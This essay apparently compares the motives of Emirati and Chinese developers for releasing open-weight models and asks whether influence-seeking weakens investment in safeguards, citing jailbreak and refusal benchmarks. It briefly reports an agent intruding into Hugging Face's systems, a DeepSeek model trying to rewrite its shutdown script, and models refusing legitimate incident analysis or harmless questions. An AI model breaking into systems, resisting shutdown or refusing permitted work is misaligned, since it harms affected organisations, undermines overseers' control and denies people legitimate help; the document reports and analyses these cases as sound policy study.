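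The funders themselves talk more about reputation and independence. In Computer Weekly's *UAE's TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models*, Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, says the UAE is "not just a consumer of frontier technologies". Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who chairs MBZUAI's trustees, described K2 Think as an example of advanced systems "developed by our institutions and shared with the world". Middle East AI News' *UAE President backs UAE-made AI reasoning model* reports that the country's president endorsed the model in person before its launch. Heads of state do not usually endorse models of 32 billion parameters, which suggests the government hoped to gain a lot of prestige from this one.

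Hacid puts more weight on independence. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the UAE Is Building a Different Model of AI Power*, he says "openness is tied to a sovereign capability strategy", meaning that governments and companies can run the models without giving up control of their data. Chinese scholars make much the same argument for domestic open models. This argument better explains why the UAE would want to own a model than why it would give one away, since a government can run its own model without releasing it.

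A more distinctive aim is to serve languages other than English. Hundreds of millions of people speak Arabic, but Aaraj says that models trained mainly on English struggle with its complex word forms and many dialects. TII and MBZUAI both build Arabic models, which are useful at home. Engineers at MBZUAI's institute have also worked on Nanda, for Hindi, and Sherkala, for Kazakh. Kazakh probably has few uses in Abu Dhabi, so Sherkala looks more like an attempt to win goodwill abroad, and a cheap one compared with building a railway or a port.

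Both institutions also hope to attract researchers. Aaraj describes TII's purpose as "long-term capacity building", with international teams passing their skills on to local ones. MBZUAI's institute has offices in Paris and Silicon Valley as well as Abu Dhabi, and its first K2 Think competition drew more than 3,000 applicants. China's laboratories also gain standing among their peers by publishing good models, but they recruit from a very large pool of engineers at home. The UAE has to either persuade many of its researchers to move there or open offices where they live.

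The Emirates differ most sharply from China in how closely they work with American companies. Beijing promotes open models partly to escape American controls on chips, and hopes that the models will help Chinese chipmakers. The Emirates have no comparable chip industry, and their models depend on American hardware. TII trained the early Falcon series on Nvidia chips, and MBZUAI serves K2 Think on Cerebras chips, which gives Cerebras a public demonstration of their speed. G42 is also a partner of OpenAI, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *UAE bets big on digitisation and AI in transition from fossil fuel*.

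A country in this position has good reason to look like a responsible partner to the United States. Free models that do not come from China might help, and replacing Qwen in K2 Think V2 would fit that aim. But none of the funders gives that aim as a reason. MBZUAI attributed the change to the UAE's own "technological sovereignty", which is enough to explain it.

The Emirati statements contain little about standards, which recur throughout Chinese policy on open AI. They mention no Gulf counterpart to WAICO, and nothing in them suggests that countries that adopt Falcon will also adopt Abu Dhabi's rules.

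### What G42 and TII promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that 16 companies, including G42 and TII, had agreed to voluntary safety commitments. The text, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, required each signatory to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Such a framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

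G42 kept its promise, launching its AI safety framework a few days before the deadline (Cabral, 2025, *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern*). In its summary of the framework, G42 names automated cyberattacks and help with biological weapons as the two dangers to watch for from the start. The framework sets four levels of safeguards against misuse and four levels of security against the theft of weights. Only the lowest security level, for models that pose no significant security risk, mentions that a model might be released as open source.

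This rule is sensible for open weights, since a developer can always decline to publish a model that is too dangerous. But it works only if someone tests each model against the thresholds before release and keeps the weights private if the model fails. G42 also promised annual transparency reports, which could show whether this happens. The first would have been due around the beginning of 2026, and it is unclear whether G42 has published it.

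Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42's came third with 24 per cent, behind Anthropic's 34 and OpenAI's 33 and ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. Its highest score was 38 per cent for governance, the rules on who makes decisions and who checks them. One reason for caution is that the study comes from SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. Another is that they scored only written commitments, so a company could do well without carrying any of them out.

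TII had published no framework by December 2025, nineteen months after it signed. Stelling and colleagues list it among six signatories that had failed to do so, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American organisation that tests AI models, also shows none from TII. G42, the other Abu Dhabi signatory, made the same commitment and kept it. G42 is more commercial than TII, with a large American investor and business partners who may ask about safety. That fits the idea that customers and investors push developers towards safeguards, but one pair of institutions is very weak evidence. TII may also have decided that its small models posed no severe risks, although the commitment was to publish a framework regardless.

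MBZUAI did not sign the commitments itself. It is therefore uncertain whether G42's framework applies to K2 Think, which the two developed together.

### The safety tests

The K2 Think report has an unusually candid section on safety. Cheng and colleagues tested the model on 100 cases from each of a range of public benchmarks and scored it from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. K2 Think averaged 0.75 across four areas.

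| Area | Average score | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.83 | 0.49, on physical dangers |
| Staying safe through a conversation | 0.89 | 0.73, on one set of dialogues |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 0.56 | 0.35, on keeping its instructions secret |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.72 | 0.37, on hidden instructions |

K2 Think was good at resisting obvious jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safeguards, but bad at resisting indirect ones. It also scored only 0.47 on refusing to assist with cyberattacks, one of the two dangers that G42's framework singles out. The tests do not measure whether the model's help would be useful to a capable attacker, so they cannot show whether the model crossed G42's threshold.

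Cheng and colleagues tested no other model for comparison, not even the Qwen model they started from, so their results cannot show whether their own training made it safer or more dangerous. The first training stage taught the model to reason at length about mathematics, code and science, along with some general conversation. The second rewarded it for correct answers to problems that a computer can check. Neither stage was aimed at safety. The team measured the weaknesses and published the weights anyway. They wrote that they were working to improve the system's handling of cyber and physical risks "in its public facing deployment", but such improvements do not reach the copies that others have downloaded.

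The developers of K2-V2, the base model for K2 Think V2, trained it to resist jailbreaks. *K2-V2* (2025) reports safe responses in more than 94 per cent of cases for most kinds of harm, such as violence and criminal activity. But more than half of the benchmarks on which the model scored below 0.8 tested jailbreak attacks. It was also far too cautious with innocent users, scoring 0.11 on one benchmark of harmless questions worded to sound dangerous. These results are for K2-V2, but when MBZUAI announced K2 Think V2, it named reasoning benchmarks on which the model did well and mentioned no safety tests.

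Falcon's documented safeguard is a legal one, an acceptable use policy that *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024) presents as a way to promote responsible use. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) forbids four uses: breaking the law, harming minors or other living beings, spreading falsehoods to hurt people, and defaming or harassing others. It covers weapons and cyberattacks only where they fall under one of these headings. TII can add prohibitions later, but they are as hard to enforce as those of any other open-weight licence. TII's announcements of the royalty waiver and the foundation mention no safety tests, and it remains unclear whether TII ran any before releasing the early models. The waiver announcement claims that the Apache licence "ensures the security and availability of safe and powerful open-source software", although a licence cannot ensure that software is safe.

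Hacid makes a better argument, that openness helps safety because more people can examine a model and report its faults. MBZUAI's releases give this some support, since outsiders with the full training data can look for the source of a dangerous behaviour as well as observe it. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) and *Jais 2* (2026) both promise in their model cards that later versions will be safer thanks to community feedback. But people who want harmful answers can keep using the old version.

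Jais has become much safer. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that the new chat models refuse far more of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, than the chat versions of Jais 2 did. The 32-billion-parameter Jais 3 refused 97.5 per cent of them. It also avoided K2-V2's excessive caution, scoring about 93 per cent on a test that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them. The 7-billion-parameter version tied with a slightly larger Qwen model for the best HarmBench result in its class.

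K2 Think, a model of the same size as the larger of these two, had scored 0.56 on HarmBench fourteen months earlier. The teams may have chosen and scored their test cases differently, but the gap is so wide that this probably does not explain all of it. MBZUAI's institute published both K2 Think and Jais 3 and did not rely on sales of either. Freedom from commercial pressure evidently did not stop it from building good visible safeguards or from releasing a model without them. Jais 3's high refusal rates on HarmBench do not show how it would behave after someone had retrained it to comply.

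## The case that Chinese releases are commercial after all

Unlike MBZUAI and TII, Moonshot and Alibaba have private shareholders who expect a return. The simplest explanation for their free models is that the companies hope to profit from them. On this view, Beijing encourages a choice that the companies make for themselves, and most of the leading models would be public without its encouragement. The evidence supports this for most developers, although DeepSeek is a doubtful case. It is harder to show that publishing weights has earned anyone much money.

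### Companies that changed their minds

In a March 2024 interview, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that publishing a leading model would very likely be irrational, and that only companies that had fallen behind might do it. Kotasthane and colleagues compare this with an interview he gave in August 2025, after Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K2. Yang then described open release as partly technical conviction and partly market tactics. He said it did nothing to improve the underlying model but helped Moonshot find customers, such as a startup that wanted to train K2 into a specialised legal assistant.

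Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and Interconnected reports that it attracted so little interest that the company decided to open its successors. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, kept its 2024 flagship closed but switched to open models after DeepSeek released R1. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's strongest advocates of closed models until the company released Ernie 4.5 as an open model in June 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute such moves partly to competitive pressure from successful open models.

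The dates fit this explanation better than a government instruction. China's 2017 AI plan already supported open source, yet all three companies kept flagship models closed. They opened them in the months after R1's release, before the State Council issued its AI+ policy. Official influence may still have played some part. Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium after the company's V3 model came out, and other executives could have seen this as encouragement to follow DeepSeek's example. But they could also see how much attention DeepSeek was getting abroad, and that seems the more likely reason they opened their models.

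### Free Qwen, paid cloud

Alibaba has the most obvious way to make money from a free model, because it is China's leading cloud company and hopes to rent out the computers that Qwen's users need. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, says open models increase demand for both training and everyday use. He distinguishes "pure-play" developers, which struggle to earn anything from open models, from companies like Alibaba and Google that also sell cloud services and applications.

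Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 34 per cent from a year earlier in the September 2025 quarter, and its AI-related revenue at least doubled. Kotasthane and colleagues credit a significant part of the growth to developers who build on Qwen. That is plausible, but customers who wanted Alibaba's closed models or just its computing power could have produced the same figures. Companies abroad can also run Qwen on Amazon's servers without paying Alibaba.

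### The toll on Kimi K3

Moonshot has no big cloud business, so it is trying to charge other companies that do. The K2 licence required only that very large commercial users display the model's name (Willison, 2026). For K3, Moonshot kept that rule and added a separate agreement for larger companies that sell access to models. The agreement applies only if outsiders get real control over the model's inputs, settings or training data. The $20 million threshold counts revenue from everything the company's group sells, so almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

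Other users do not pay the charge. A bank can run K3 for its own staff for free, and a software company can build K3 into particular features of a finished product. Customers who use K3 through Moonshot or one of its certified partners are exempt too. The licence therefore lets K3 spread freely among users while charging resellers, who would otherwise keep all the hosting revenue.

China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot is seeking up to 30 per cent of what the three American companies earn from K3 services. The talks were at an early stage in August 2026 and might not have led to a deal. Moonshot needs an arrangement like this because it is short of computing power and had to suspend new subscriptions in the rush after K3's launch.

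The clause is also good evidence of Moonshot's priorities. Interconnected points out that American officials may have no legal power to stop a company from using a file it has downloaded, but they have several ways to forbid a contract with a Chinese supplier. By insisting on contracts, Moonshot made K3 easier for Washington to block. A developer that mainly wanted its model in as many American data centres as possible would have been unlikely to take that risk.

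Another Chinese startup, MiniMax, has also tightened its terms, limiting free commercial use of its M2.7 model. BestHub, a website for programmers, attributes the change to cloud companies that host open models at prices the models' developers cannot match. One website's account is weak evidence, but it describes the same problem that K3's licence is meant to solve.

### Revenue before and after the weights

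Moonshot's revenue has grown very quickly. LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026), a report on the company's planned share listing, puts its annual recurring revenue at $100 million in early March 2026 and $300 million in mid-June. Yang Liang's *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (2026), relaying Bloomberg reporting, says the figure had passed $1 billion by August and that Moonshot was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year.

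These totals include chatbot subscriptions as well as the API. Before K3 came out, a Moonshot executive said the API brought in more than 70 per cent of company revenue, according to Li Xinma (2026), in *在K3爆火之际，来聊聊Kimi的商业化前景*. DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI welcomes Musk challenge as enterprise API revenue hits 70%* (2026) attributes the same percentage to business customers, so the API's exact share is uncertain. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, cites reports that API revenue has tripled since K3 came out.

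It is much less clear that the free weights caused the increase. For the eleven days before the weights came out, K3 was available only through Moonshot's own service. On 18 July, during that period, the company's president, Zhang Yutong, announced that recurring revenue from businesses had multiplied, with the biggest one-day rise in Moonshot's history. The promise of weights or the reputation of earlier open Kimi models may have attracted some of these customers, but a closed K3 might have sold just as well that week.

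Moonshot released K2.5, an open model, in January 2026. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad* (2026) reports that within days the company was earning more abroad than in China. It is also unclear whether these customers came because the model was open or because it was good and cheap.

### Fame first, API income later

Zhipu gives the plainest account of how fame from open releases is supposed to make money. Li Zixuan, its director of product, said in an interview for ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook* that R1 had shown the company's leaders that a developer could become famous by publishing a model and still earn something from its API. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," he said, in a passage quoted by Cheung and Wang. In AI Proem's *First Chinese LLM to IPO*, he adds that Zhipu has no cloud business of its own, so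 the model and its API have to be the selling point.

Li's other reason was trust. He said that a Chinese company has to be open to get into the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". An American bank may refuse to send its data to Beijing but be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines, where it can inspect and test the model.

These two reasons are somewhat at odds. The buyers who distrust a Chinese API are the ones least likely to pay for it later, and Zhipu published GLM-4.5 under a standard licence that lets an American cloud company host the model without paying Zhipu. Openness wins Zhipu users in the United States, but the income has to come mainly from less suspicious customers elsewhere. Li Xinma reports that 74 per cent of Zhipu's 2025 revenue of 724 million yuan came from installing models on customers' own equipment rather than from the API. Revenue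 reached 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026 alone, so API income may now be growing, but the total does not show by how much.

Chinese developers have good reason to seek foreign buyers, even difficult ones. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of reports for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) find that text models and general assistants earn little inside China and that growth now comes from foreign demand. A developer can therefore want users in Indonesia and Brazil as much as any diplomat does, simply to earn revenue.

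### Share prices and staff

Fame can also bring in money from investors long before it brings in enough from customers. When Zhipu and MiniMax were preparing to list in Hong Kong, Juro Osawa of The Information described them as unprofitable startups still looking for sustainable revenue. By September 2026, Zhipu's shares were worth $66 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Investors valued Moonshot at about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 and $35 billion after it released K3. It was then seeking funding at a $50 billion valuation and had filed for its own listing.

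Investors value DeepSeek, the extreme case, at around $74 billion, roughly a thousand times the 475 million yuan (about $70 million) it took in during the first seven months of 2026. They are evidently not paying for current sales, and a free model that gets a startup onto the front page of the New York Times, as K3 did for Moonshot, is good advertising for its shares. But investors also value companies with closed models highly. The Next Web (2026) put OpenAI's value above $850 billion in June and Anthropic's at around $965 billion.

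Researchers gain standing from publishing a model, which may also help a company hire, but rivals can then see whom to poach. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot to raise $2 billion at $20 billion valuation* (2026) reports that competitors were pursuing Moonshot's core staff and that the company planned to give employees many more share options to keep them. A high valuation makes those options more attractive. Recruitment alone probably does not justify giving away a model that cost so much to train.

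### ByteDance, and the argument inside Alibaba

Free release is not clearly the best way to make money from a model, since not every Chinese company does it. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, still keeps its Doubao model closed, presumably because its apps already have an enormous audience and it needs the publicity less.

Alibaba has gone back and forth on releasing its models' weights. After it withheld those of Qwen 3 Max, Chinese media reported in January 2026 that its engineers wanted to publish everything while its managers cared more about API revenue. Cheung and Wang, who summarise these reports, say the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. Each side could argue that its policy served the company, since publishing the weights would bring Qwen more users and withholding them would bring in more money per user.

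*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that three days after K3 appeared, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights. According to a Tencent news headline of 13 August, carried alongside LatePost's report, a Qwen 3.8 model of that size was open. The timing suggests that a rival's free model had made a closed flagship less valuable, though Alibaba may have planned the release earlier.

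These cases strengthen the claim that the companies decide what to release, though they weaken the claim that open release is profitable. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that they had felt no government pressure to close their models, and they described Alibaba's closed releases as a business decision. The executives had reason to be tactful, since officials had recently been discussing limits on foreign access with some of the same companies. Still, if the government were directing the releases, it would probably not have tolerated a closed Doubao or a public quarrel at Alibaba.

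### How much the state contributed

Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford concluded in December 2025 that government support contributed substantially to the success of China's open models but was not the only cause. Like the subsidies described earlier, this support seldom paid developers directly to publish weights. The state also paid to educate many of the engineers.

The Stanford study's finding is about why open models succeeded, not why companies chose to publish them. A state-educated engineer can work on a closed model just as well. The finding is therefore compatible with an entirely commercial motive, and it also explains how a company with that motive could produce a model worth publishing.

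Since then the state has moved from supporting these companies to owning parts of them. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. China Mobile, a state telecommunications company, invested in Moonshot in May 2026, and KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets USD 50 billion valuation ahead of Hong Kong IPO* lists the National AI Industry Investment Fund among the reported lead investors in a later round. A state shareholder may only want a profit, but it could also ask for favours. Startups that plan to expand abroad often resist state investment because it makes foreign customers nervous, which is consistent with putting sales first.

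Sharma thinks the contrast between commerce and strategy is partly false. In her account, Chinese models are free, but they earn money through cloud and API services and support domestic chips and data centres. She describes the results persuasively, but leaves open who decides when the interests of company and state conflict, as they would if the government wanted Alibaba to publish a model it preferred to sell.

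### The American comparison

American companies also publish weights for business reasons. Meta's free Llama models supported a company that earns its money from advertising, and their licence, like K3's, restricts some large commercial users. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when people run models on them. OpenAI makes its money from closed models but published gpt-oss-120b, which in December 2025 was the highest-ranked American open model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. OpenAI presumably lost few sales, because gpt-oss-120b is weaker than the models it sells.

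The US government also supports open-weight releases. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 argues that open models could become global standards and therefore have geopolitical value, but it leaves developers to decide whether to publish. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of copying the abilities of Anthropic's Fable by training K3 on its outputs, but affirmed American support for open-weight models in the same statement. Sharma reports that officials were also considering sanctions on Moonshot and liability for American companies that host Chinese models, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations warned against broad restrictions.

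Official approval in Beijing does not make Qwen a state project, just as few people would call Llama one because the White House likes open models. Chinese companies' freedom to choose seems real, but they have less room to refuse the government and their freedom seems easier to take away. Moonshot had to move its legal home from an offshore company to mainland China before regulators would let it list, and some DeepSeek executives have reportedly faced restrictions on travel.

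### A scale of motives

Developers fall on a scale based on who pays for their models and what those payers need in return. The scale excludes ByteDance because its flagship models are closed.

| Developer | Position | Main reason | What would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBZUAI | State-funded, no reliance on sales | A university close to the government builds the models | Income from a paid service that covered the cost of training |
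| TII | State-funded, with some commerce | It waived Falcon's royalties, but its parent council helped launch AI71 | Accounts showing that AI71 pays for Falcon, or that it earns nothing |
| DeepSeek | Mixed | Partly state-owned, with small sales for its value | Prices and profits like an ordinary company's, or state money given on condition that it publishes |
| Zhipu | Mostly commercial | Listed and selling fast, but with state investors and government customers | Proof that Beijing pays for its foreign projects |
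| Moonshot | Mostly commercial | It charges resellers, but has state investors | A state investor with a say over releases |
| Alibaba | Commercial | Free models feed its cloud, and it has withheld a flagship to sell access | A costly release made at official request |
| Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI | Commercial | Each earns its money from another product | Government payment for publishing weights |

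DeepSeek is the hardest to classify, partly because it has changed. In 2024 Liang called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earned the company respect. The private hedge fund that DeepSeek grew out of was then funding it, so it didn't need money from customers or the state, and prestige is probably the best explanation for its release of R1. By August 2026, according to Graylin, DeepSeek had no conventional business model, and its valuation rested on its standing as a national champion and the expectation of state support. It does sell an API, and LatePost reports that it is widely expected to list its shares in the first half of 2027. New shareholders might push it towards the commercial end of the scale, unless they invest because they expect the state to protect it.

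Better evidence on Moonshot may come sooner. It filed its listing application confidentially, but it has to publish a prospectus before it sells shares in Hong Kong. The prospectus should show how much Moonshot earns from companies that host K3 and whether its state investors have any special rights.

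## Whether seeking influence instead of revenue weakens the reason to pay for safeguards

A developer's place on the scale from state-funded to commercial matters for safety only if its motive changes what it will spend on safeguards. There is a plausible argument that it does, and that a backer in search of influence will spend less than a seller:

1. A seller has reasons to pay for safeguards, because unsafe products lose customers and bring lawsuits.
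2. A developer that gives its model away to spread it has no sales to lose and may face less liability.
3. Safeguards cost adoption, since refusals annoy users and safety work delays the release.
4. Much of the harm falls on people in other countries, to whom the backer does not answer.
5. A backer that seeks influence therefore spends less on safeguards than a seller would.

The argument that a state seeking influence instead of revenue has less reason to pay for safeguards holds only if nothing else gives it a reason to pay. The argument is also more convincing for robust safeguards than for visible ones. A state that offers a model to foreign ministries does not want it to insult officials, so it will pay to keep the model polite even without revenue. It is less clear what would make the state pay for safeguards that withstand retraining.

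### What a seller gains from a safer model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the seller's incentives as a game between one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that pay to use it. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. The agencies, not the provider, suffer the fines and lost reputation. But a safer model is worth more to the agencies, so the provider can charge them a higher fee. The same safety work benefits every firm that uses the model, so it becomes more profitable as the number of firms grows.

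Tsoy finds that the provider may still spend too little on safety, even by the industry's own standard. The agencies would be better off as a group if they paid for more safety, but each negotiates its fee separately, and the provider receives only part of the value it creates. In this model, higher fines for accidents increase total spending on safety but also reduce profits.

Tsoy does not analyse free weights, but the equations suggest what would happen if the fee fell to zero. The provider would get nothing back for its safety work and would stop doing it. The agencies would carry on, because each one adds to the provider's work until safety reaches the level that suits its own business. Total safety spending on each agency's model would fall only if the provider had been doing more than the agency would have done by itself. This is fairly reassuring about bad legal advice, but not about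 misuse that harms strangers, whom the agencies have no business reason to protect. Tsoy's analysis excludes catastrophic risks.

Companies that sell AI models have not been especially open about safety. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested other models privately, but most of these companies are commercial, and the desire for revenue was evidently not enough to make them publish. This also happens outside China. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

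### Liability for a free model

European law partly supports the idea that a free release escapes liability. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes developers of software, including AI, liable for harm from defective products even if nobody proves they were at fault. Member states must apply it by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* lists this exemption among the changes lawmakers agreed in December 2023. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, a victim can sue that company but not the original developer.

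The exemption is narrower than it appears, because a product can be free of charge and still commercial. The directive's examples of such products include those supplied in a sponsoring campaign and those made for a publicly financed service. Alibaba gives Qwen away to sell cloud computing, so it would struggle to call the release non-commercial. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires resellers to pay, so it probably does not count as free and open-source. MBZUAI has a better claim to the exemption, although it launched K2 Think with a company.

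State funding does not settle whether a model is supplied commercially. According to the European Commission, the Cyber Resilience Act, a related European law on the security of digital products, also covers open-source software only when it is supplied commercially. Under the act's recital 18, as reproduced by Prighter, how a developer financed its work should not count in deciding this.

Liability therefore depends on how a developer supplies its model, and many developers seeking influence would be liable on the same terms as sellers. But the directive gives neither group much reason to pay for robust safeguards. It entitles people to compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss or for damage to property used only for work. If an intruder used a free model to wreck a company's systems, the company could claim nothing under the directive. Even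 if it could claim, it would first have to find out which model the intruder had used.

### What refusals and delays cost

An incident in July 2026 shows how refusals can reduce goodwill. An AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's response team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that the team first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but these refused to process the records because the records contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the sensitive records in-house.

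The episode was good publicity for Chinese models. A South China Morning Post column, *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026), presents it as proof that closed models are not inherently safer. The headline goes further than Commey's account, in which GLM-5.2 helped investigators work out what had happened.

A laboratory can also lose users when its models are unavailable. On 12 June 2026, a US order cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's latest models forced the company to disable them worldwide. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 days later, and its shares rose by as much as 48 per cent, according to the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026). A laboratory that spends an extra three months on safety tests could expect to lose some users to a rival in the same way.

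Safeguards can reduce adoption, but this does little to distinguish seeking influence from seeking revenue, because a seller loses users too. The companies behind those APIs were sellers, and they turned away a customer with legitimate work, apparently judging the safeguards worth the lost goodwill.

### Harm at home and harm abroad

Even if much of the harm falls abroad, some of the people who strip safeguards from Qwen will be in China. A company can ignore a fraud committed with its model as long as nobody blames it, but a government has to police the fraud and repair hospital networks after an attack.

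China's leaders do worry about this. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi followed his praise of openness in his Shanghai speech with a demand to "ensure security and controllability". China's main regulation on generative AI also commits the state to emphasize development and security equally. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that analysts expect tighter rules as models like GLM-5.2 catch up with the best closed ones. In October 2026, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

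A state can protect its own public without making the weights any safer. According to Commey, China's 2023 rules set content, data and security requirements for services open to the public. They do not apply to research or internal use, and they give the government no power to recall copies abroad. A Chinese provider can add filters to its domestic app while a user in Lagos downloads the weights without those filters.

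Concern for domestic harm should therefore lead first to safeguards on domestic services, and to robust safeguards in the weights only for dangers that filters at home cannot stop. Cyberattacks are the best example, because an attacker abroad can use a Chinese model against a Chinese power company. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the October draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code. The ban fits this pattern, but guarding a strategic asset would explain it equally well. Beijing has much less reason to spend money on preventing fraud in Swahili. Domestic harm gives the Emirates even less reason to pay for safeguards, since a small country suffers only a small part of the harm that a worldwide release can do.

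### Whether a state has more trust to lose

A country can't shed a tarnished reputation by rebranding, as a company can. If DeepSeek's weights helped someone cause a disaster, foreign ministries might also become suspicious of Qwen, Kimi and WAICO. According to an article in Just Security, the country whose models become the world's building blocks will gain lasting influence over security, standards and trust, as well as commercial returns. On this view, a state gives models away to gain trust, so it would be foolish to skimp on the safeguards that preserve it.

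DeepSeek, which is partly state-owned and has low sales relative to its valuation, offers some evidence for this. On 3 December 2026 it published a risk policy that requires separate approvals for its hosted service and its open weights, so a model could be approved for one but not the other. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available for download and with the leading closed models. DeepSeek published the policy about a week after an outside test by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also describes restrictions on publishing weights.

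DeepSeek's policy is evidence against the prediction that a developer with little revenue will not bother with safeguards. But the policy is only a promise, and comparing new models with those already available could weaken it. If DeepSeek accepts a danger once a rival has released an equally dangerous model, each laboratory's release will make the next one easier to approve.

It is also unclear which kind of trust foreign governments care about. A ministry that fears another American cut-off may want only a reliable supply and not ask how the model behaves after retraining. A scandal also hurts the model's backer only if people can connect the harm to the model, which is difficult when the criminal ran it on a private computer. The fear of losing trust is therefore a strong reason to pay for visible safeguards, and it becomes a reason to pay for robust ones when outsiders such as Concordia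 AI test the models and publish the results.

### Patience, haste and pleasing the customer

A funder with no sales targets can wait for safety work to finish. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this idea mathematically as a game. A laboratory first decides how long a head start to give defenders with a new model before releasing it to anyone else. Defenders then hurry to find and patch software flaws while attackers hurry to exploit them. The laboratory's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a fixed amount for each week of delay. As that amount rises, the best head start gets shorter.

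One estimate of the best head start for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. The estimate relies on a panel of AI-simulated experts for the abilities of attackers and defenders, so the figure is only illustrative. The direction of the result is more useful. If the main cost of delay is a missed quarter of sales, a state-funded institute should be willing to wait longer.

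But Landolt and colleagues assume that the laboratory cares about the defenders' welfare. A backer that did not care would have no reason to wait, however little it lost by waiting. A backer seeking influence also has deadlines. Moonshot announced K3 the day before Xi opened the Shanghai conference, perhaps by coincidence, and a model that a head of state has endorsed is awkward to postpone. MBZUAI had no sales targets, yet it published K2 Think with weaknesses that its own team had measured.

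Seeking revenue also has bad effects on safety. A company that delays a release while its rivals put out new models loses customers. The customers it keeps are paying for a model that does what they ask, so they often see a refusal as a fault in the product. Özcan and colleagues distrust both influence and revenue as motives, and want release decisions to be based on demonstrated safety instead of "ideology, precedent, or commercial pressure".

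### The view that openness decides

The motive may hardly matter, because publishing the weights has the same effect whoever does it. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall takes the spread of Chinese open models as a sign that safeguards can do little when they depend on the developer's control. If users can train a safeguard away, money spent on it prevents less harm, so a company seeking revenue has as much reason to save that money as a state seeking influence does.

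*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) offers a less technical explanation, which is that open models are often less safe than closed ones because many are research artefacts that nobody prepared for general use. This explanation fits K2 Think, which came from a university, at least as well as one based on its funding.

Open weights might also lead to safety work that the developer doesn't pay for. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) acknowledges that open weights remove a company's filters, but argues that releasing them makes independent security research cheaper and that everyone can use the resulting tools. It adds that people easily get around the safeguards of closed models too.

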